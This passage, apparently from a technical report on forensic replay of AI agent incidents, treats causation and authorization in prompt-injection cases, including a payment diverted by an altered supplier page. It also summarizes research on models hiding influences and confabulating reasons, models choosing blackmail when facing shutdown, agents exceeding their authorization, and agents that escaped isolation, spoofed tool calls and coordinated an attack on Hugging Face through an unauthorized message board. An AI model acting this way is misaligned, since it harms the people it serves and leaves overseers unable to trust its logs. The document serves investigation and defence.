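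*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) gives a reason to check an agent's claims about the user. Ou altered the internal states of six open-weight models so that they treated a request for a haiku about one subject as a request about another. When asked to quote the request, the models named the planted subject in 47 of 48 combinations of model and subject. When the prompt also included a reminder of the true subject, one model's reasoning often invented an explanation for the conflict, such as that the user had corrected themselves. It did so in 46% of cases with the most explicit reminder. An attacker who controls only a web page can't alter a model's internal states, so the experiment doesn't show how often prompt injections have this effect.

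*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that explaining an answer one has chosen differs from justifying one that someone else has imposed. An investigator should therefore ask for reasons only in runs where the agent made the payment itself. If the investigator inserted the logged payment into a clean-page replay and asked about it, the reply would only show how the agent justifies a payment it might never have made.

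### How often models mention what influenced them

Researchers have studied this question mostly by inserting hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, select the cases where the hint changed the answer, and check whether the model acknowledges the hint in its reasoning. An early-2025 evaluation found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in only 39%.

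Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Depending on the model, the hint was acknowledged in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it had changed the answer. The rate also varied by kind of hint, averaging 53.9% across the models for hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user and 35.5% for those that appealed to consistency.

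The newer results are better on the whole but vary widely. They also depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgment. In earlier research, Young applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases and got overall acknowledgment rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. All these models were answering exam questions, so the rates for agents with tools, or for the leading closed models of 2026, may be quite different.

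A keyword search in Young's study found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment, but final answers also tend to be shorter and may leave out many things. Either way, a final message that doesn't mention the page is weak evidence that the page had no effect.

Asking the model afterwards why it acted may not help much. Hao and colleagues asked the three models why a name was missing from the list. When the planted reasoning was blatantly hostile, such as a declaration of hatred for humans, the models admitted to it in 1.0%, 5.1% and 17.9% of cases. When it sounded plausible, the rates were 14.2%, 35.3% and 70.9%. The models usually gave an unrelated explanation instead, such as wanting a more diverse list.

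An investigator could ask the agent for a prediction instead of an explanation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked models whether a particular edit to the prompt would change their behaviour, then made the edit and sampled 30 new responses. In one example, a model misread a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model did so in only 1 of 30.

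They also trained two small models to make such predictions about themselves and each other. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other did, so there was no evidence that a model has special access to the causes of what it does. If this holds for larger models, an agent's opinion about the page deserves about as much weight as that of another capable model that has read the same log. An investigator who can run the replay has little need for either opinion.

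### Testing one sentence of the reasoning

An agent may give several reasons for an action in its reasoning, and the investigator may want to know which of them mattered. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning one sentence at a time. They restarted the model just before a sentence, let it continue 100 times, and kept the continuations in which the new sentence differed in meaning from the original. They then compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that included the original sentence.

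Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step changed the answer more than sentences that did calculations. In the invented case, it would therefore be better to start with "I'll use the new account" than with the sentence that copies the digits. But the main study used one 14-billion-parameter model and ten maths problems, so the pattern may not hold for agents making payments.

A model may also restate an idea after an investigator has removed it from its reasoning. If the altered page is still in the context, the agent can repeat the same conclusion a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the rest of the reasoning.

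Macar and colleagues used this method on four models that had chosen blackmail in a test scenario where they faced shutdown. Some of the reasoning included statements that the model's survival came first. These statements disappeared after about one to four resamplings, and removing them had almost no effect on how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival were mostly rationalizations. The test removes only what a model writes, so it can't rule out that a wish to survive influenced the models without appearing in the text.

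### When the provider withholds the reasoning

Some providers do not release their models' raw reasoning, so Hao and colleagues left closed models out of their study. Without that reasoning, an attack is also harder to trace through a log. *AgentTracer* (2026), a method for finding the injection behind an agent's action, is less accurate when it has only the tool records.

The second and third replays are still possible, because the agent writes new reasoning in both and the investigator only has to count who receives the money. These replays are enough to measure the page's total effect and test most of the reasons the agent gives afterwards. The investigator can also edit any text visible in the log, such as messages between tool calls, tool call arguments and notes saved to memory.

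The first replay is usually impossible because nobody outside the provider has the reasoning that the investigator would need to keep. A provider could run it if it stored the hidden text and could put it back unchanged. A summary can't replace that text because it may leave out the attacker's number or make a tentative conclusion sound firm.

Missing reasoning can also distort a fixed-history replay. If the original agent could still read its earlier reasoning when it paid, but the replayed agent can't, the two have different contexts even before the investigator changes the page. In that case, the investigator should restart the agent from where it opens the page, so that it writes its own reasoning about the version it reads.

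## Influence is not the same as overstepping permission

Suppose an employee asks the accounts agent to pay Alice, a contractor, without giving her account number. The agent looks the number up in the company's payee directory and pays her. If an investigator blanked out the directory entry and replayed the run, payments to Alice might fall from 48 of 50 to none. Under monotonicity, the probability of necessity would be 100%, higher than the 93% for the altered page in the payment test. Yet the payment to Alice was proper. The agent needed her account number to pay her, so whatever supplied it would be a but-for cause of the payment.

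A large effect in a replay shows that the agent relied on an input. Whether the agent overstepped depends on what the user or deployer permitted it to do. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) measured how far existing defences against injection confuse influence with overstepping.

### The same action with a value from another source

Ahad and colleagues built 24 cases around four actions: sending money, sending an email, adding a user to Slack and adding a participant to a calendar event. Each action needs a particular value, such as Alice's account number. In one version of each case the user's request supplies the value, and in the other a legitimate tool returns it. The user's permission, the value, the action and its intended effect are the same in both versions.

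They used two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, to score both versions with a measure based on CausalArmor. The score is the request's support for the action minus the outside text's support, so a lower score makes the action look more like an attack.

Moving the value from the request to the tool lowered the score in all 24 cases with both models. The mean change was −1.18 with Llama (95% interval −1.28 to −1.08) and −1.01 with Gemma (−1.15 to −0.88). With Llama, the request's support fell by 0.43 and the tool's rose by 0.75, which together account for the 1.18. The measure correctly reflected the value's new source, but a proper action now looked more like an attack.

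For comparison, the researchers scored a similar action that the user had not permitted, such as paying Mallory instead of Alice. On average, it scored 0.53 lower with Llama and 0.46 lower with Gemma than the permitted action that used a tool's value, so the score contains some information about real attacks. But the harmless change of source moved the score farther on average than the change of recipient did, by 0.65 with Llama and 0.50 with Gemma. This pattern held in 23 of the 24 cases with Llama, but only 14 with Gemma.

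A defence could try to separate the two kinds of action by flagging only those that score below some threshold. The table shows the results at CausalArmor's default threshold of zero and at one low enough to flag no permitted action.

| Scoring model and threshold | Permitted actions flagged | Unauthorized actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, zero | 30 of 48 | 36 of 48 |
| Llama, no false alarms | 0 of 48 | 12 of 48 |
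| Gemma, zero | 35 of 48 | 44 of 48 |
| Gemma, no false alarms | 0 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

To avoid false alarms, the defence would have to miss 75% of the unauthorized actions with Llama and 62.5% with Gemma.

The same dependence on tools appears in ordinary benchmark tasks. Ahad and colleagues examined 29 sensitive decisions from 25 harmless tasks. The user's request was the stronger influence in 75.0% of the decisions where it supplied the necessary value, but in 16.7% of those where the agent had to look the value up. The sample is small, and the interval for the difference runs from 16 to 94 percentage points.

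### From a score to a block

Unlike defences that only compare a score with a threshold, AgentWatcher identifies the text that influenced an action and has a model judge it against written rules. When the outside text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged 4 of the 24 permitted actions and 21 of the 24 unauthorized ones. When the outside text contradicted the user, it flagged all 48 actions, including those where the agent correctly ignored the contradiction.

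AttriGuard, which re-runs the agent with weakened outside text, blocked 47.1% of permitted actions and 36.3% of unauthorized ones in 240 tests of each kind. The 95% interval for the unauthorized block rate minus the permitted one runs from -36 to +15 percentage points, so the tests don't show that AttriGuard is more likely to block either kind.

AttriGuard automatically let through every call that the re-run exactly reproduced, which included 138 unauthorized calls but only 70 permitted ones. Its judge model reviewed most of the other calls and blocked 85% of the unauthorized ones it reviewed, compared with 66% of the permitted ones. As the automatic passes show, an action that recurs after an edit may still be one that the user never allowed.

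AttriGuard is still useful despite these results. Ahad and colleagues also ran complete tasks with outside text that contradicted the user, and the unauthorized outcome they were watching for occurred in 24.3% of runs without AttriGuard and 2.9% with it. They had predicted that AttriGuard would make users lose more of the outcomes they had authorized when the text conflicted than when it agreed, but the opposite happened. After AttriGuard blocked an unauthorized action, the agent still did what the user wanted in 12 of 13 runs. When it blocked a permitted action, the user lost the intended outcome in all nine runs. A company may accept some wrongly blocked payments to stop an attack. An investigator who treats influence as wrongdoing makes the same kind of error about a person or a firm, but has less excuse because the investigator has time to check the permission separately.

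The study has several limits. The researchers designed its 24 cases to isolate one change, so the cases can't show how often the problem occurs in practice. They also supplied the unauthorized actions in the scoring test instead of having an agent choose them. CausalArmor's code was unavailable, so they reconstructed its score from the published description. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, attacks succeeded 3.4% of the time against the reconstruction, compared with at most 0.6% in Kim and colleagues' tests of CausalArmor. The scoring models are also old, and newer ones might give different numbers.

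The basic point still holds, because it follows from the example of Alice without any experiment. The experiment adds evidence that the confusion can be larger than the signal from a real violation. *APEX* (2026), a later paper on defending agents, cites the result and notes that some recent systems instead use the user's task to work out what is allowed.

### Overstepping without an attack

The opposite mistake is to assume that an agent stayed within its permission because nobody attacked it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on 286 tasks. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts the user's sensitive code in a forum reply, although the user had only allowed it to consult the forum.

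Agents did something outside their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious injections (17.6%). The count covers only the forbidden actions listed for each task, so the agents may also have overstepped in other ways.

Influence and permission can therefore combine in any of four ways:

| | Permitted | Not permitted |
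|---|---|---|
| **An outside input drove the action** | The agent finds Alice's number in the directory and pays her. | The altered page leads the agent to pay the attacker. |
| **No outside input drove the action** | The employee gives Alice's number and the agent pays her. | The employee asks the agent only to check an invoice, and the agent pays it. |

### Letting outside content decide

Two 2026 papers offer similar rules for what outside content may do. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) allows it to inform and guide a task, but not to authorize a departure from the user's request. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) allows it to fill in details that the request left open, but not to change the type or scope of the task or what the user authorized. The directory entry for Alice satisfies both rules because the employee chose whom to pay and the directory supplied only her number.

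The rules are harder to apply when the user lets outside content determine what the agent does. Suppose the employee says "do everything on this to-do list", and an outsider who can edit the list adds a payment to their own account. A replay without that item would show that the item caused the payment. But the employee asked the agent to do everything on the list, so the payment was literally within the request.

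He and colleagues don't intend AttriGuard to stop cases like this, because the attacker can get anything done just by adding an item to the list. That is a sensible limit for a defence designed to detect steering, but it doesn't settle whether the employee permitted the payment. The employee may have believed that only colleagues could edit the list, and may have meant to permit only the kind of errand that normally appears on it.

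A general rule against obeying outside text also doesn't settle whether an agent overstepped its permission. Under OpenAI's first Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, models were to treat instructions inside tool outputs as information by default, according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. But a user can have good reason to depart from that default. Weng and colleagues point out that an agent asked to "do what Alice asked in her email" can't carry out the request if it treats the email purely as data.

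I think the employee delegated the choice of errands within some limits, even if nobody wrote them down. An order for printer paper would probably fall within those limits, and a large payment to a stranger probably would not. To find the limits, the investigator needs the list's editing history and earlier versions, the company's rules on payments, and the employee's account of who was supposed to add items. Labelling the list "trusted" isn't enough to establish them, since *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) notes that trusting a source does not authorize every instruction in it.

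A narrower delegation is easier to judge. In an example from He and colleagues, a user tells an agent to read a web page and email Alice if it is in English, or Bob otherwise. Translating the page from English to French would have a very large effect, because it would change the recipient every time. The user's instructions allow both of those emails, but they don't allow an email to Carol, whatever the page said.

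An agent can choose one of the two permitted recipients and still break the user's rule. If the page is in French but contains a note saying it counts as English, an agent that believes the note will email Alice when it should have emailed Bob. Weng and colleagues call this a condition injection, an attack that makes the agent accept a false condition and take the wrong branch. The investigator can detect it by applying the user's rule to the page by hand and comparing the result with the agent's action.

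Whether an agent overstepped its permission is less clear when the user delegates a kind of action but gives no rule for the details. In one task in *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), the user asks an agent to set up a service, which includes registering a webhook, an address to which the service will automatically send notices. The user never names an address, and text on a web page supplies the attacker's. The paper counts the registration as unauthorized because the user had not chosen where the account's billing notices would go.

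That is right for an attacker's address, but under the paper's definition the user has authorized no address at all, so an agent that followed an honest setup guide would also overstep. This seems too strict for everyday use. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects. An investigator could ask whether the user's purpose narrows the choice. For example, "Pay Alice" limits the agent to Alice's accounts, and "Set up the service" would normally limit it to addresses that the user's company controls.

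### A false fact with no instruction

Now suppose the attacker changes only the account number on the supplier's page. The page contains no instruction. The agent reads the number and pays, much as it did when it looked up Alice's number in the directory. Replays of the two payments could give identical counts, because both times the agent relied on a source it had reason to consult. The supplier payment is wrong because the account number belongs to somebody else, and the investigator has to ask the supplier or its bank to establish that.

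Automatic checks have trouble with this for the same reason. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) tests defences on 78 tasks where the attacker replaces a true value with a false one of the same type. A defence that lets the page supply only an account number will still accept the attacker's account number, because it has the right type.

ARGUS, the defence built by Weng and colleagues, checks for supporting evidence. If a document justifies a demand with "per compliance policy", ARGUS rejects that as a basis for action unless the agent has already retrieved a policy that supports it. This should catch many invented justifications. But a plain number on the supplier's own site might still pass, because the employee's request gave the agent a good reason to look there.

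The employee wanted the supplier to receive the money, so the agent's transfer to the attacker fell outside what the employee had authorized. But the agent may not have disobeyed any instruction, given what it could know at the time. The investigator should report both points, because "unauthorized payment" alone can sound as if the agent knowingly ignored a limit.

In the invented case, the agent had some warning, because the invoice listed the supplier's real account number and the web page showed a different one. If the company had instructed the agent to stop when bank details disagree, the agent broke its instructions. If the company had instructed it to trust the website over the invoice, it followed them. If the instructions didn't cover the conflict, the investigator should report that rather than invent a rule after the loss.

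### A finding in two parts

An investigator should therefore report what caused the action separately from whether the agent had permission to take it, and support each finding with its own evidence.

| | What drove the action | Whether the agent had permission |
|---|---|---|
| **Question** | How much less often would the agent have done this with a different input? | Did the user or deployer allow this action, with these details? |
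| **Evidence needed** | The rebuilt context, baseline replays and edited replays | The request, the system prompt, company rules, any approvals, and the true facts about the people and accounts involved |
| **Evidence that can mislead** | The order of events, or the agent's own explanation | The size of the input's effect, or the fact that the agent had access to the tool |

ARGUS offers some evidence that both questions are needed. Before allowing an action, it checks whether reliable evidence supports the action's details and whether the action stays within limits drawn from the user's request. Against 320 attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, ARGUS reduced the attack success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%. The rate rose to 11.2% without the evidence check, and to 8.1% when ARGUS compared actions with the raw request instead of the extracted limits. The agent completed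 87.5% of harmless tasks with ARGUS and 92.5% without it.

To decide whether the agent overstepped its permission, the investigator can adapt the "authorization contract" that Zhang, Li and colleagues wrote for each of their test tasks. Each contract contains the user's instruction, what would count as completing the task, and which actions would exceed the instruction. They judged completion and authorization separately, since an agent can finish a task and still overstep. The contract should be written from documents that existed before the loss, by someone who hasn't seen the replay results. Someone who has seen them may be tempted to assume that whatever the harmful input caused was forbidden.

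The contract has to cover the details of a tool call as well as the choice of tool. Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, a different system from the AgentSentry described earlier, record a source for each detail, and whether the agent copied it, derived it from something else or generated it. The agent reports this itself, so an investigator should check it against the log. For the invented payment, the record might look like this:

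| Detail | Who or what was entitled to settle it | What settled it in the harmful run |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | The employee | The employee named the supplier. |
| Amount | The invoice | The invoice |
| Account number | The supplier's true bank details | The attacker's text on the supplier's page |

The payee and the amount are correct, so the problem is the account number. A test of whether the agent completed its task might miss it. In 13 of the 420 complete runs by Ahad and colleagues, the agent passed the benchmark's success test even though the outcome the user had authorized was lost.

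The company's decision to let the agent pay without human approval doesn't change the finding on permission. That decision made the agent able to send money to any account, but the employee had asked it to pay one supplier. Zhang, Li and colleagues draw the same distinction in their tests, which leave forbidden actions technically possible, so an agent may be able to delete a file without having permission to do so.

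For the original invented case, the two findings could read:

- **What drove the payment:** Restoring the supplier's page reduced payments to the attacker from 41 of 50 replays to 3 of 50. The altered page was probably necessary for the logged payment.
- **Whether the agent had permission:** The employee asked the agent to pay the supplier. The supplier's bank confirms that the account belongs to somebody else, so the transfer was outside the employee's request.

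The second finding doesn't depend on the replay counts, and would be the same even if restoring the page had made no difference. More replays can't resolve a doubt about permission. The investigator could add "pay only the account on the invoice" to the request and see whether the agent obeys, but that would test how the agent responds to a clearer instruction, not what the employee meant by the original one. With the shared to-do list, the replays might show beyond reasonable doubt that the added item caused the payment, while the company has no record of who could add items or what the agent was allowed to buy. The investigator should report the cause as established and the permission as unresolved, and say which records are missing.

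## What a replay result can prove in a dispute

If the company sues to recover its money, it only has to show, as in most civil cases, that the altered page more likely than not caused the payment. US lawyers call this standard the preponderance of the evidence, and English lawyers call it the balance of probabilities. For but-for causation, it means a probability above 50% that the money would not have gone to the attacker if the page had been clean.

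The earlier replays put that probability at about 93%, well above the standard.

### The doubled-risk argument

Courts have used the same arithmetic in toxic-tort cases, where people claim that a drug or chemical made them ill. A study may show that the chemical raises the rate of a disease, but some people get the disease without it, and often no medical test can tell the two groups apart. Lawyers therefore turn to the relative risk (RR), which is the rate of disease among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. They estimate the chance that the chemical caused a particular exposed person's illness as

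probability of causation = 1 − 1/RR

When the relative risk (RR) is 2, half of the exposed people who fell ill would have done so anyway, so the probability that the exposure caused a given person's illness is 50%. Any higher RR makes causation more likely than not. In 1995 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, rejected claims that the anti-nausea drug Bendectin had caused birth defects, partly because none of the claimants' epidemiological experts said that the drug more than doubled the risk.

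This is the formula given earlier for the probability of necessity under monotonicity, with p₁/p₀ as the relative risk. For the altered page, the relative risk is 82% to 6%, or 13.7, and stays above 4 even at the least favourable ends of the two intervals.

The payee check is a closer case. Correcting its response lowers the rate from 82% to 30%, which gives a ratio of 2.7 and a probability of 63%. With 50 replays of each kind, the 95% interval for the ratio is about 1.8 to 4.3, so the true ratio could be below 2. The company might still win on this point, because the civil standard doesn't require 95% confidence and most of the interval lies above 2. But an investigator, unlike most epidemiologists, can quickly collect more data. With 200 replays of each kind, the interval would narrow to between 2.2 and 3.4 if the rates stayed the same.

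### Objections to the argument

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins object that a ratio below 2 doesn't show that causation is unlikely. The formula counts only the extra cases. A chemical may also have brought on the disease earlier in people who would have got it eventually, and those cases don't raise the total. Replays can also miss a cause when another input would have led to the payment anyway. In the earlier example of two altered pages, the formula gives each page only a 2% probability of causation, although either was enough to produce most of the payments. A defendant therefore can't rely on a low ratio alone.

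Another objection is that an average may not fit the person in court. A doubled risk in a study could be the average of a tripled risk for half the people and no increase for the rest. The chemical would then have caused two-thirds of the illness in the first group and none in the second.

Some philosophers and lawyers also doubt that statistics alone should ever decide a case. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published an example in 1977 in which 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. The organizers sue one spectator and know nothing else about him. He probably didn't pay, since 501 of the 1,000 didn't, yet it seems wrong to hold him liable on that basis.

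Replay counts are less open to this complaint because they describe the agent that made the payment, in the context where it made it. But they still describe runs other than the logged one, so an investigator should present them alongside evidence about the logged run, such as a record that the agent submitted the attacker's account number to the payee check just after opening the altered page.

### Replays compared with population studies

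A replay is stronger evidence than a population study in one respect, because the investigator changes the page in the same context that led to the loss and doesn't have to rely on other companies' cases.

A replay is weaker evidence if the model or the tools may have changed since the loss. Suppose the developer has since trained the model to resist hidden instructions, and new replays produce 4 bad payments in 50 with the altered page and 3 in 50 with the clean one. The formula would give 25%, and the defendant could argue that the page probably didn't matter. But the low rate of bad payments would only show that the new model resists the attack.

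The 93% also assumes that the replay is faithful, and its interval covers only chance variation between runs. If a court had no other evidence and gave the company no credit for an unfaithful replay, it would have to be about 54% sure that the replay was faithful for the overall probability to reach 50% (0.54 × 0.93 ≈ 0.50).

### What an opposing expert would attack

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The testimony must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply those methods reliably to the facts of the case. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that many courts had left the jury to weigh whether testimony met these requirements. A 2023 amendment made clear that the side offering the expert must first show the judge that the testimony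 more likely than not meets them.

An opposing expert can challenge a replay result in five obvious ways. The table matches each challenge to the requirement it fits best, though some fit more than one.

| Attack | How it could arise in the payment case | Rule 702 requirement | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair replacement | The restored page also undid a legitimate change by the supplier. | Reliable application to the facts | The supplier's backups and the payee check's specification |
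| Unfaithful replay | The rebuilt context left out a company instruction or a note in the agent's memory. | Sufficient facts or data | The full log, the system prompt, the memory and the baseline replays |
| Selective reporting | The investigator tried four replacements and reported one. | Reliable methods | A dated plan and the results of every run |
| Substitute model | The investigator used a newer version of the model. | Reliable application to the facts | The original model, or evidence that it has not changed |
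| Poor definition of "same action" | The investigator counted any bank transfer as a repeat. | Reliable methods | The counting rule and the raw tool calls |

An unfaithful replay can be hard to notice. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored saved database files in AppWorld, the simulated set of apps, the software could keep using databases already in memory instead of the restored files. No error appeared, and only a comparison of the restored data revealed the problem. In the payment case, a fault like this could leave the attacker registered as a payee at the test bank while the investigator believed the bank's records were clean.

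Replays take little effort to run, so selective reporting is easier than in most medical research. A plan written in advance helps, but investigators often have good reasons to depart from it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp added two comparisons to an experiment after seeing its first results, and chose which results to treat as primary once they knew both sets. They disclosed this, and also that they had misstated the times of their amendments by five to eight minutes. When such changes are disclosed, an opposing expert can still attack them, but the judge can decide how much they matter.

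Following the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert*, courts applying Rule 702 also consider a method's known error rate. That would be a problem for a party that relied on software to find the decisive step in a run, since Shah validated *Causal Agent Replay* only on synthetic models. Comparing the payments an agent makes when it reads two versions of one page is easier to defend because it is an ordinary controlled experiment, and its controls help show whether the set-up works.

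### Machine output without an expert

A company without an expert could buy a tool that prints "cause: supplier's page, 93%" and offer the printout through an employee who only ran the tool. Proposed Rule 707 would cover this kind of evidence. Under the draft that Furman's committee prepared in May 2026, AI output would have to meet the same four requirements if a human witness would need to be an expert to offer it. The party offering the output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, although a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. That party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

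Rule 707 is not in force. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* records that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish an earlier version, with the Department of Justice dissenting. After public comments, the committee decided in May 2026 to study the proposal further instead of advancing it. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee planned a small conference on the draft for the autumn. The American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others told the committee that parties are already presenting AI evidence without experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

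Even if the draft became law, it might not cover every part of a replay. A payment in a replay is something the agent did in an experiment, and a witness can describe it without giving an expert opinion. A judge model's verdict that two differently worded payments are equivalent looks more like an expert opinion. Rule 702 already applies if an expert uses either the payment or the verdict to reach a conclusion.

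### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) updates the law on defective products and counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death or injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, or loss of data that isn't used professionally. The directive doesn't cover the invented payment, because the victim is a company that lost money.

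Suppose instead that a consumer's agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction and destroys the family's only copies of its photographs. The Directive could cover that loss. The consumer would have to prove that the agent was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused the damage, but two of the Directive's articles make this easier.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough to make the claim plausible can obtain relevant evidence from the defendant. This could include much of what would answer the five attacks, such as full logs, tool specifications, raw tool calls, earlier test results and records of changes to the model. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and courts can protect trade secrets. A court can also order a party to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when a log runs to millions of words. Defendants can also ask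 the claimant for evidence, such as the agent's instructions or the browser history.

Article 10 then allows a court to presume part of the case:

- If the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the claimant has established a defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.
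- If the claimant still faces excessive difficulties after disclosure, especially because of technical complexity, and shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court presumes whichever the claimant can't prove, or both.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. A missing log would help the claimant establish a defect, but the first presumption doesn't extend to causation. The last presumption may matter most when the provider has withdrawn the original model and only a substitute remains. Replays with the substitute and the log might together be enough to show that a causal link is likely. The defendant could answer with replays in which the agent destroys the photographs just as often after reading a clean page.

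The clean-page test shows that the hidden instruction mattered, but the Directive requires a link between the damage and the product's defect. If the alleged defect is that the agent could delete files without asking, the investigator should leave the instruction in place, add a confirmation step, and count the deletions again. A newer model that resists the attack doesn't prove that the old one was defective, since Article 7 rules out treating a product as defective solely because a better one exists.

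Nobody knows how strictly national courts will apply the presumption for missing evidence. Taylor Wessing's *Product Liability Directive*, written for life-sciences companies, notes that a court may or may not treat a merely technical breach the same way as missing key information.

### When one side holds the logs, the model and the tools

The Directive eases the burden of proof because manufacturers "have expert knowledge and are better informed than the injured person," as quoted in a National Law Review article. With agents, this imbalance also affects who can run the experiment. In the payment case, the company has the log and the system prompt. The model developer has the model, and perhaps the hidden reasoning and the random numbers. The tool provider knows why the payee check returned "verified", and the supplier has the old versions of its website. If one firm had built the model,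 supplied the tools and hosted the agent, it might hold nearly all of this evidence.

That firm could run replays privately and produce a report only if the results helped its case. It could also withdraw the model before anyone else could test it. Receiving the logs wouldn't fully correct the imbalance, because the other side would still need the model to run its own replays. Article 9 covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and the text doesn't settle whether a claimant can demand access to a model to run new tests.

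A US federal judge can tell the jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to keep them from the other side. Ordinary deletion under a 30-day storage policy might not meet that test.

The parties could reduce the problem by agreeing on a test plan before anyone runs a replay. A neutral expert could then run the replays on the developer's premises, so that the developer keeps its model secret but can't choose which results to release. Both sides would need to agree quickly, while the original model still exists.

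### The Hugging Face investigations

Two investigations published in August 2026 show how much access outside reviewers can get, and what that access can leave out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's models escaped isolation during cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an outside review in which two staff members of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

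The reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from an unauthorized message board the agents had set up. They traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, questioned OpenAI researchers, and used other AI agents to search and classify the records. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after one agent confirmed a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. METR also concluded that impossible tasks had contributed by leading agents to look for ways to cheat.

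Edited replays could test both explanations. An investigator could restore an agent to the point just before it read about the break-in, replace that message with an unrelated one, and count how often the agent still joins the attack. To test the other, the investigator could give the agent a solvable task. METR's account of its data and methods describes no such replay. The reviewers couldn't have run one on the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

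OpenAI's summary of its technical report lists three aims: to reconstruct what the agents did, explain why safeguards failed, and describe how the company is preventing a recurrence. These aims don't include replays with edited inputs, though OpenAI may have run some internally. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, criticizes the report for including almost none of the models' own words. That omission would also make it harder for an outsider to reconstruct what any agent had read.

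Even if the model had been available, the logs would have made a replay difficult. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those METR examined, contained spoofed tool calls, in which an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. These transcripts still recorded the output that the agent read, so an investigator could restore its context from the text. But an investigator who reran the logged commands to rebuild the state of the computers would be running the wrong commands. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity. A run-forward replay would need some substitute for the hundreds of other agents posting to the board.

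METR took no payment for the review apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, but OpenAI chose the dates in scope and could redact non-public information. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to ask whether an agent would have done something worse under different circumstances. Its own review did not address that question. Answering it would require running the agent again, so developers would have to preserve the model in a form that outsiders can test.

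### What a replay report should disclose

Besides the replay certificate described earlier, Pakhomov and Nijkamp want a count of failed restorations. A report for use in a dispute needs more, because the reader may be an opponent looking for what the investigator left out. It should disclose:

1. The question, the plan and the date of the plan, with every later change and whether the investigator had seen results before making it.
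2. The source of each part of the rebuilt context, including anything missing, inferred or possibly altered.
3. The model's name and version, its settings, the dates of the replays, and the evidence that it is the model that caused the harm. The report should clearly identify any substitute.
4. Which tool responses came from the log, from live services or from stand-ins, and how the software handled calls that were not in the log.
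5. The full text of the suspect input and its replacement, the reason for choosing that replacement, and the results of any others the investigator tried.
6. The point where the replay started, which later steps stayed fixed, and whether the agent wrote its reasoning afresh.
7. The rule for deciding that an action was the same, with the raw actions so that the other side can count them again.
8. How often unedited replays agreed with an independent reference, and how many attempts to restore the agent failed.
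9. The counts for every baseline, edited and control replay, including crashes, exclusions and exploratory runs.
10. The calculation from those counts to a probability of causation, with its interval and the assumption of monotonicity.
11. Who ran and paid for the replays, who controlled the records and the model, what anyone withheld or redacted, and how the other side can repeat the test.

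## Dividing blame among attacker, tool provider, deployer and model developer

In the invented payment example, any of three changes would have prevented much or all of the loss. The earlier replays tested two of them, a clean page and a correct payee check. The third is capping the agent's payments below the invoice amount, which would have made the payment tool refuse the transfer every time.

| Change | Rate of payment to the attacker | Probability of necessity |
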